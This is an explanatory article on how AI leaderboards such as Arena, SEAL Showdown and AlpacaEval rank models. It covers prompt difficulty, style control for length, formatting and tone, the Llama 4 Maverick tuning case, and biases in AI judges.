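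The stricter rule makes each question harder without changing its content. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent tries gets all five right only 86% of the time, while a model that always fails the same 3% of questions, in every variant, still scores 97%. Many of the leading models' mistakes must therefore be on questions they get right on another try or in another wording.

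Requiring five correct answers in a row can reverse a ranking. A model that always fails the same 4% of questions scores 96% with or without this rule. A model with a 98% chance of being right on every try scores 98% on single tries, but only 90% when it has to get five in a row. The five models' average does not show whether any of them changed places. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam may not be a good guide to how reliable the models are with text.

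### When one ability is not enough

Item response theory with a single ability cannot produce the reversal between A and B. As long as α is positive, the model with the higher ability θ has the better chance on every question. Harder questions may widen or narrow the gap, but they can change the order only by chance. If two models change places for any other reason, the hard questions must require something that the easy ones don't. For example, A might make fewer mistakes in routine work, while B is better at long chains of reasoning.

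Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses essentially the formula above with a whole benchmark in place of each question. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though none of the six models met the standard on any task.

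Two models that tie on the index were 17 points apart on the work tasks, which suggests that the tasks aren't just harder tests of the same ability. Epoch reported that the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The benchmarks may miss these weaknesses because questions with one right answer seldom test for them. But the tasks and the graders all came from one organisation, so the gap may not carry over to other kinds of work.

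### How Arena finds hard prompts

Arena uses a language model to label prompts by difficulty, because most prompts have no answer key and it can't count how many models solve them. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) set out seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt counted as hard if it met at least six of them, and about 20% of prompts did at the time.

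By November 2025, about a third of prompts were in the Hard category. That month the site added a stricter category, Arena Expert, which included about 5.5% of prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes these as only the hardest prompts from expert users.

These labels describe what a prompt asks for, not how well models answer it. Every leading model may still handle a specific, technical and complex prompt well, in which case votes on it will do little to separate them.

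The Hard list now includes nearly half of all votes, partly because Arena began counting votes from converted direct chats in May 2026. The table compares three of Arena's text lists as of 22 November 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads all three.

| List | Votes | Leader's score | Lead over second place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 9,241,799 | 1,527 | 7 |
| Hard Prompts | 4,463,398 | 1,547 | 2 |
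| Software & IT Services | 3,086,586 | 1,549 | 1 |

Harder prompts have not widened the gap at the very top. It isn't clear that they have narrowed it either, because all three leads are smaller than the leader's margin of error, which is ±10 points even on the overall list.

Each list has its own zero point, so Gemini's higher score on the Hard list does not mean that it is better at hard prompts than at easy ones. If Arena still sets the zero on both lists by giving the same older model the same score, Gemini's lead over that model is 20 points larger on the Hard list. Item response theory would predict this larger lead, because harder questions can separate strong models from weak ones without separating the strong ones from each other.

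### Who gains on expert prompts?

LMArena compared the general and Expert scores of 139 models on 1 December 2025, after adjusting for answer style. It calls the difference between a model's two scores its "expert advantage". Again, because the zero point is arbitrary, a model's expert advantage is meaningful only in comparison with other models'.

The 42 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, had a median advantage of +15, compared with −9 for the other 97. Newer models also tended to gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 series and its o3 and o4 models were between +14 and +35, while its GPT-4 family was between −13 and −39. Google's small open Gemma models did worst of the groups LMArena describes, at −33 to −70.

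Most of this is consistent with expert prompts widening the gaps between strong and weak models without changing their order. But in LMArena's favourite example, two models changed places. With thinking off for both models, Grok 4.1 narrowly led Claude Opus 4.5 in the general ranking, by 1,465 to 1,460. On expert prompts, Claude led by 1,545 to 1,440, and Grok's expected share of wins against Claude fell from 50.7% to 35.3%.

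LMArena chose this pair because it was extreme, so some of the 105-point gap is probably luck. Both models were also new, and if each had collected 5,000 votes, only about 275 would have been on expert prompts. Each Expert score would then have a margin of error of about ±40 points, and the gap would have one of about ±55. The gap is larger than its margin, so its direction is probably right even if its size is not.

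The two models' ranks in other categories support this. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from January 2026, Opus 4.5 ranked 5th overall and Grok 4.1 ranked 6th. But across all eight lists in the overview, Opus ranged from 1st to 7th and Grok from 6th to 21st.

The example does not show LMArena's broader claim that expert prompts separate models better. A pair that is far apart overall can be close on expert prompts, and a comparison of hand-picked pairs will leave it out. Expert scores are also based on only 5.5% of the votes, so their margins of error are about four times as wide, and noise alone would spread equally good models further apart on Expert than overall. A fair test would compare the gap between every pair of models with its margin of error.

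### Easy prompts on a voting leaderboard

When two models both solve a question on a static benchmark, both get the point and the question doesn't affect which ranks higher, but in a battle the voter can still pick a winner. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". The answers often hardly differed, yet voters chose a winner 79% of the time.

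The researchers found something similar in mathematics. They selected 2,143 battles on problems with a definite answer, where two AI judges agreed on which models were right. Both models were right in 67% of these battles, yet voters picked a winner in 56% of those. Only one model was right in 23% of the battles, and voters chose it 74% of the time.

In this set, voters chose a winner between two correct answers in about 38% of battles, which is more than the share in which only one answer was correct. They may have had good reasons, such as a clearer explanation. But a ranking based on easy problems will mostly reflect those reasons, while one based on problems that only some models can solve will depend more on which models answer correctly, if voters can tell. That alone could make models change places between an easy list and a hard one.

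### Difficulty or subject?

To see where rankings diverge, Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 subjects and ranked the models by win rate in each. They calculated Spearman's correlation between each subject's ranking and the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), front-end web development (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76).

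The rankings diverge on simple queries, which are among the easiest prompts on the site, as well as on harder ones. Categories with fewer votes also have noisier rankings, which lowers the correlation between them even if the true order of the models is the same.

Some models moved too far for noise to be a likely explanation. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. Even across all 2,809 combinations of 53 models and 53 subjects, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. The model was strongest on algebra (95% of battles won) and advanced number theory (92%).

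None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain these wins, and its explanation was Claude's precision with structured data. This is a guess, because Arena's data don't include voters' reasons.

Other moves have little to do with difficulty. Kimi K2 fell 16 places on prompts about political and historical disputes, where it took sides more often than most models. Only 1,158 prompts were of this kind, or about 44 battles per model, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

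### A ranking for each prompt

The next step is to predict a ranking for any given prompt instead of using fixed categories, but each prompt supplies almost no data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* reports that, in a set of 128,287 battles, different pairs of models almost never answered the same prompt.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method that researchers connected with Arena published in 2025, gets around this by learning from similar prompts. The researchers train a language model to predict each competitor's Bradley-Terry strength on a given prompt. During training, they adjust the model to make the actual votes as probable as possible under the predicted strengths. Averaging these strengths over a collection of prompts gives a ranking for that collection.

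The researchers also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted chance of winning. The router reached first place on Arena in January 2025. This is good evidence that model rankings differ between prompts in partly predictable ways, because a router can only beat the best single model if other models are better on some prompts. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, since the router could also have gained by predicting which style voters would like.

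A simpler method comes with margins of error. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, give each model m the strength

θₘ(x) = β₀ₘ + β₁ₘx₁ + … + β₁₀ₘx₁₀

Each x is 1 if the prompt has a certain tag and 0 if not. The ten tags are the seven criteria for hard prompts plus code, maths and creative writing. Each of a model's βs is the number of points it gains or loses, relative to the other models, when a prompt has the corresponding tag.

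To find the range of ranks a model could have on a given kind of prompt, the researchers

1. calculate the difference in strength between the model and each rival,
2. put a confidence interval around every difference, wide enough that all of them are right together 95% of the time,
3. count the rivals that are clearly stronger and those that are clearly weaker.

The counts give the model's best and worst possible ranks, as in Arena's rank spread, except that Arena compares the intervals around separate scores.

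Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied this to ten models on each of the ten tags. Only 2 of the 100 resulting ranges contained only one rank, and for nine of the tags at least two models could have been first. The table shows some of the results, with the range of possible ranks in brackets.

| Model | Complexity | Specificity | Problem-solving | Code | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
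| ChatGPT-4o | 1 (1–5) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 (1–6) | 2 (2–9) | 1 (1–8) | 3 (1–6) | 5 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 3 (1–8) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (6–10) | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 5 (1–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) |

The first three columns are all criteria for a hard prompt, but models rank differently on each. Grok-4 is first when a prompt is specific and ninth when it calls for problem-solving, and Qwen-Max's places are nearly the reverse. A model's place on the Hard list therefore depends on how often prompts meet each criterion.

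The results for combinations of tags are more dramatic and, I think, less reliable. Grok-4 ranks last of the ten models on complex coding prompts, where the margin of error allows no other rank, and first on creative ones. Yet Moondra and colleagues ranked Grok-4 third of 52 models overall using votes from the same public dataset, in which about 30% of prompts concern software. The complex coding score is the sum of the effects of the six tags that define the category. If a tag matters less when the others are present, the sum overstates their combined effect, and the margin of error does not account for that. Fitting scores directly to the votes on complex coding prompts would be an easy check.

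A second experiment by the same team shows the danger of extrapolation. It takes votes on five models, including two versions of GPT-4 and Vicuna-7b, a small model from 2023, from an older dataset of about 55,000 battles, and fits a straight line relating each model's strength to prompt length. Between 14 and 88 tokens, the two GPT-4 versions are clearly first and second and Vicuna is clearly last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could hold any rank. This doesn't mean Vicuna is as good as GPT-4 on long prompts, because the effect of uncertainty about each line's slope grows with length until it outweighs every difference between the models.

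### A few rankings in place of one

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a small set of rankings, because a single ranking hides too much and a ranking for every prompt is hard to publish. They count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the winning model at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. They fitted 389 rankings to groups of votes defined by language and task, then looked for the smallest set that covers most votes. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

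The comparison looks decisive, but rankings with no predictive value could do just as well. Some of the 389 rest on as few as 50 votes. With so little data, a model that has won its only two battles gets an enormous score, and the ranking predicts almost every battle with near certainty. If such predictions were coin flips, each ranking would cover half the votes, and at least one of five unrelated rankings would cover

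1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%

At the 65% threshold, one of the paper's algorithms picked the rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese maths, Arabic programming and Romanian domain knowledge. These five probably don't represent the main groups of opinion among Arena's voters. The overall ranking covers few votes because it rarely makes confident predictions, which is correct when two models are nearly equal.

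The paper also points out that 72% of the votes that pick a winner cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models. That is normal too, and doesn't require groups of voters to disagree. A model with a 100-point rating lead is expected to win 64 of 100 battles against its rival. The rival's 36 wins cancel 36 of the leader's, so 72 of the 100 votes cancel out.

A better test would fit the rankings to some of the votes and use them to predict the rest. For each battle, it would choose a ranking based on the prompt's language and task before looking at the vote. If the five rankings predicted those votes better than a single ranking did, that would be strong evidence for using all five.

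Even without the 96% figure, MiniMax's rise in mathematics and the router's success are both reasons to publish more than one list. Jung and colleagues built an interface where users choose the subjects they care about, give each a weight and see the resulting ranking.

The number of votes limits this approach. Across Jung and colleagues' 53 subjects, each model averages about 70 battles with a clear winner per subject, so its win rate in a subject has a margin of about ±12 percentage points. That many battles is enough to see that MiniMax stands out in mathematics, but far too few to rank most neighbouring models.

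## Do people vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers?

The operators of two voting leaderboards, Arena and SEAL Showdown, each found that people tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. On Arena, length affects votes far more than formatting does. Arena now corrects its main text ranking for both. When it first tried the correction in 2024, one model fell from 6th place to 18th.

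### How style control works

A model that gives good but terse answers can get the same plain Bradley-Terry score as one that gives weaker, longer answers under neat headings, since both might win half their battles. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control to separate the effect of style from that of quality. The method controls for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Models mark the last three in Markdown, a notation in which two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold.

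For each feature, the calculation takes the difference between the two answers in a battle and divides it by their total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

If the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, dividing the difference by the total gives 20/1,020, or 0.02. If they have 40 and 20 tokens, the difference is still 20, but the result is 20/60, or 0.33. The same gap therefore counts for much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

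LMSYS then "normalizes" each result, which fixes the size of one unit, and adds it to the regression as an extra column. The chance of a win becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, each z is the difference in one style feature, and each g is that feature's coefficient. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficients together. The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone, as if every battle had been between answers of equal length and formatting.

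Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, and its answers are typically one unit longer. A's log-odds of winning are 0.405. If the length coefficient is 0.249, as LMSYS estimated, length accounts for 0.249 of that and A's strength for the remaining 0.156. Adjusting for length shrinks A's lead from 70 points to 27, so A would win about 54% of battles at equal length.

The regression can separate the effect of length from that of quality only because the length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer than everyone else's, we couldn't tell from the votes whether A won because of length or quality. But A's answers are sometimes longer than B's and sometimes shorter. If A wins more often when its answers are longer, the regression attributes the difference to length.

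However, a model's answer to a given prompt may be longer because it contains more useful content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The coefficient therefore reflects answer quality as well as a preference for length, and whether a ranking should remove the whole effect is a separate question.

### What happened to the 2024 ranking

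Before the correction, five models shared sixth place on Arena because their confidence intervals overlapped. The table shows where each of them ended up.

| Model, 6th before correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
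| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini are small, cheap models, and many users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. Unlike them, Claude 3 Opus, a large model, rose from 16th to 10th. In LMSYS's table, Llama-3.1-405B stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS writes that it also rose "substantially".

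Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the other three rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, the formatting coefficients include much of its effect. Most of the apparent preference for lists seems to be a preference for long answers. Formatting explains little of the preference for length, since removing the formatting variables raised the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

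Even so, correcting for formatting alone moved some models further than correcting for length alone. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th with the length correction and to 8th with the formatting correction. The size of a model's correction depends on the coefficient and on how much its answers differ from its opponents', so a model that writes answers of ordinary length with unusually little formatting will gain little from the length correction and more from the formatting correction.

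### How much is one unit of length?

In a later version of the regression, from April 2025, the length coefficient was 0.2381. LMSYS's formula uses the ordinary logistic function, so the coefficient is in natural log-odds. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer should win

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2381)) = 55.9%

of battles. Multiplying 0.2381 by 174 converts it to about 41 Arena points. That is more than the gap between first and tenth place on the current text leaderboard, but what it means depends on the size of the unit, and LMSYS does not define its "normalize" step.

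If one unit meant a value of 1 for (A − B)/(A + B), two answers would differ by a full unit only when one of them was empty. A more realistic pair of 650 and 350 tokens would differ by 0.3 units, which corresponds to a difference of 12 points.

More likely, one unit is a standard deviation, the typical spread of that ratio across all battles. LMSYS notes that coefficients must be normalised before they can be compared, which is the usual reason for dividing by a standard deviation. The formula also applies "normalize" to a difference already divided by the total, so the word must refer to a further step. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for illustration, 650 tokens against 350 would be a difference of exactly one unit, worth the full 41 points.

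So the 41 points probably reflect an ordinary difference in length between two answers rather than an extreme one. A model with long answers gains the full 41 points only if its answers are, on average, a full unit longer than its opponents', and many models will be much closer to the middle.

### Emoji and a cheerful tone

Chen, Chiang and colleagues presented the April 2025 version in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models on Arena sounded more emotional than older ones. They added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. To measure tone, they had an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort each model's side of the conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive, and instructed it to ignore the user's messages.

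The table shows the coefficients and their equivalents in Arena points. The last column comes from a second regression without the variables for length, headers, lists and bold text.

| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points per unit | Coefficient without length and formatting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.2381 | 41.4 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 5.0 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 3.5 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 2.3 | – |
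| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.7 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | −0.6 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −7.4 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −4.5 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 2.5 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 5.0 | 0.0419 |

Emoji had practically no effect once the regression accounted for tone. Cheerful answers did better than neutral ones, but part of their advantage came from being longer or more heavily formatted. The gap between the coefficients for very positive and neutral answers fell from 0.088 in the second regression to 0.054 in the full one.

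The raw win rates suggest a much stronger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles, which corresponds to a lead of about 98 points, while the gap of 0.054 corresponds to only 9. Much of the difference may arise because strong models also tend to be cheerful. Their cheerful answers would then often win for other reasons, and the regression attributes those wins to the models' strengths. The units could also explain some of the difference, because a switch from neutral to very positive would be worth more than 9 points if the researchers standardised the tone columns.

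Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspect that users in these battles had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". A harsh answer to such a prompt is better, so even tone can't always be separated from substance.

When the regression included all these features, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more sober style, rose.

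### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the Maverick model with an Arena result from an experimental version that differed from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control on. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

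Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top (Willison, 2025). He said the released version had no such tuning.

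Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, while the released version ranked thirty places lower. Length and formatting, as Arena measures them, therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the two. Tone probably explains some more. The tuning may also have changed the content of the answers, which counts of headers and tokens don't measure. Luck could have contributed too, since Meta could choose among the many models it had tested on Arena before the launch. Thirty places may not have been a very large gap in quality, because many models' scores differed only marginally, as The Decoder points out.

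The case shows that style control can correct only for features that someone has thought to count. A developer can train a model on voters' preferences without knowing which features sway them.

Arena promised at the time to update its rules. A mid-2025 version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, still did not require the tested model to match the released one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, does require this when a developer wants a public score before the model's general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the two are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

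Developers may still tune a model to please voters, provided they release that same model. They may also choose a public model's system prompt on Arena, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Developers could use it to request long answers or a friendly tone. A customer who uses the model without those instructions would get different answers from the ones people voted on.

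### Slower answers also win

A second voting leaderboard, with different users, supports the finding on length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which people talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally shows them a second answer from another model, and they pick the better one without knowing which model wrote which. Most prompts are conversational, and only 12.4% concern programming.

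The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These shares are not adjusted for the strength of the models. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on Showdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any correction, so some of the wins by longer answers were probably due to quality.

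Scale AI corrects for style as Arena does, by adding columns to a Bradley-Terry regression, but it uses different features. It measures length by the plain difference in tokens, so 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20. It combines all Markdown elements into a single count. It also includes loading time, because users watch the models write both answers and can see which one takes longer.

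All three features raised a model's chance of winning, though the report does not give the sizes of the coefficients. The table shows how seven models' ranks changed with each correction.

| Model | No correction | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
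| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Scale AI suggests that users may unconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but says something else could explain the link between loading time and votes. One possibility is that the slower answers are better. The regression already includes a strength for each model, so the effect has to come from battles in which a model took longer than it usually does, and a model may take longer because it is reasoning more. In that case, correcting for loading time penalises a model for reasoning that improved its answer. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh.

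The formatting correction is easier to justify for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, because they did not consistently format their answers in Markdown through the API and Scale AI showed users the unedited output. Both models scored higher once the regression accounted for formatting, and o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. The other two corrections returned it to ninth.

### Style control on Arena today

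Arena's text ranking now uses style control by default. Arena made the switch between April 2025, when The Decoder described style control as an option users could activate, and 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there, so it went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores while it studied the difference. A style coefficient estimated from ordinary chats may therefore be wrong for other uses.

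The scores in the November top ten listed earlier are almost certainly corrected for style already. LLM Reference, a website that copies Arena's data, labels the style-controlled text list the "default view". Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527.5 points on that list on 28 October 2026, almost the same as its 1,527 in the November top ten.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so anyone can check how far a model moves. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* shows the two ranks side by side in a copy of the text ranking from 12 June 2025. The top two models, both from Google, kept their places. Four others, within 8 points of each other, shared third place without style control but ranked 2nd, 4th, 6th and 8th with it. The model in 8th place was from xAI.

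Scores in the current top ten are close enough for similar changes. At the 2025 coefficient, a model whose answers were on average a quarter of a unit longer than its opponents' would gain about 10 points without the correction, which is nearly the gap between third and tenth place.

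## Do length and formatting sway automated graders?

AI judges tend to favour longer and more heavily formatted answers, but the size of the effect depends on the judge and on what counts as bias. A program that checks answers against a key does not reward length or formatting, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the format is unexpected.

### AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 805 instructions that represent what people asked an early chatbot. For each one, an AI judge compares a model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval showed the judge the two answers in random order but at first did not adjust for length, because its developers had found that people had similar biases.

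Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how far length alone could move the win rate, using GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. They ran several models three times: as usual, told to be as concise as possible, and told to give as much detail as possible. Against its own usual answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. That gap would be about 313 points on Arena's scale.

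To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

P(model preferred) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γ]

Here logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh flattens large values: it gives 0.76 for one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and never more than 1. A very long answer therefore gains little over a long one. The coefficient φ, which has its own value for each model, measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length.
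- In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows difficult instructions to favour one of the two models.

The length-controlled win rate is the regression's average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Ignoring the instruction term, its ordinary win rate is 55%, because the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76, which more than offsets the lower strength. At equal length, its win rate would be 40%.

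The table shows the win rates of four models before and after the correction.

| Model | Brief | Usual | Wordy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

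The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7, but Claude 2.1's only from 15.2 to 12.1. Some of the remaining range may reflect a real difference in quality, because a brief answer can leave out something useful.

The correction also changed the order of models. When the models answered as they usually do, Mixtral ranked ahead of the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 before the correction and behind both after it. On the full leaderboard, the older GPT-4's answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, and it rose 20 places to 9th. A Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel, which gave unusually long answers, fell from 2nd to 10th.

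A developer who knows the formula can try to exploit it by cutting all of a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to the answers' short length and predicts a much better result at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

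### Judges and markdown

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer judges between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference and +1 means markdown always won.

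To test the effect of length, Soumik paired short answers with versions that Gemini had padded without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the padded ones 178. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter, so the score is based on actual length.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
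| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik writes that formatting mattered more than length for every judge, but Llama's figures show the opposite, though the difference is too small to mean much. With 50 pairs, a length score has a margin of error of up to about ±0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may also be chance. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Position had almost no effect, as no judge's preference for a position was above 0.04 when both answers were identical.

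The graders' preference for markdown depended on the subject. Claude chose the markdown version every time for maths and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Some of the preference for markdown in technical answers may reflect easier reading rather than bias.

To check this, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama picked plain prose in 3% of the pairs and called the rest ties.

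This is a very small sample of people. The 57% has a margin of error of about ±13 points even if all 60 choices were independent, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. The Gemini judges clearly favored markdown more than these two readers did, but two readers cannot show what readers in general prefer. Arena's much larger set of votes also suggests that people's preference for formatting is weak, since formatting had only a small effect on the votes once the regression accounted for length.

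### Do judges like length more than people do?

People also tend to choose longer answers, so a judge that does the same may just be matching human preferences. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 12 judges with human annotators on the same 2,205 pairs of answers. The answers came from several models and covered seven languages, including English and Yoruba. Annotators and judges rated each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

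Averaged over languages and criteria, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the annotators' rate by the most, 11.3 percentage points. GPT-5 exceeded it by 3.7 points, while Phi-4-mini was 2.0 points below it. However, Phi-4-mini is a poor example of an unbiased judge because only 63% of its verdicts were usable.

On overall quality, the gap was −0.2 points when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter, and +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. This suggests a length bias, though Mikhailov and colleagues warn that content varied along with length. They had only one annotator per pair, so they could not measure how often two people would disagree.

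Ties probably explain part of the gap. Each tie seems to count here as half a choice for each answer, which moves the measured preference towards 50%, and the judges declared far fewer ties than the annotators. For example, if annotators call 40% of pairs ties and pick the longer answer in 70% of the rest, their overall preference for longer answers is 62%. A judge with the same preference that never declares a tie will score 70%, so it will appear 8 points more biased than the annotators.

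This matters most for safety, where annotators declared ties 94.6% of the time. On overall quality they did so only 13.8% of the time, which could create a gap of at most 7 points, so ties cannot explain all of the 9.1-point gap on pairs of very unequal length. When annotators declared a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

### Estimating bias and strength together

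Another approach is to estimate the judge's biases from the same verdicts that produce the ranking, much as style control does for human votes. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Katoch, Selby and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(A preferred) = logistic(θ_A − θ_B + γ + βz + λ_A − λ_B)

where γ is the advantage of an answer's position, z is the standardised difference in length, β is its effect, and each λ is the judge's favouritism towards that model. The full version also lets the position effect vary between judges and combines these comparisons with grades that the judge gave to single answers.

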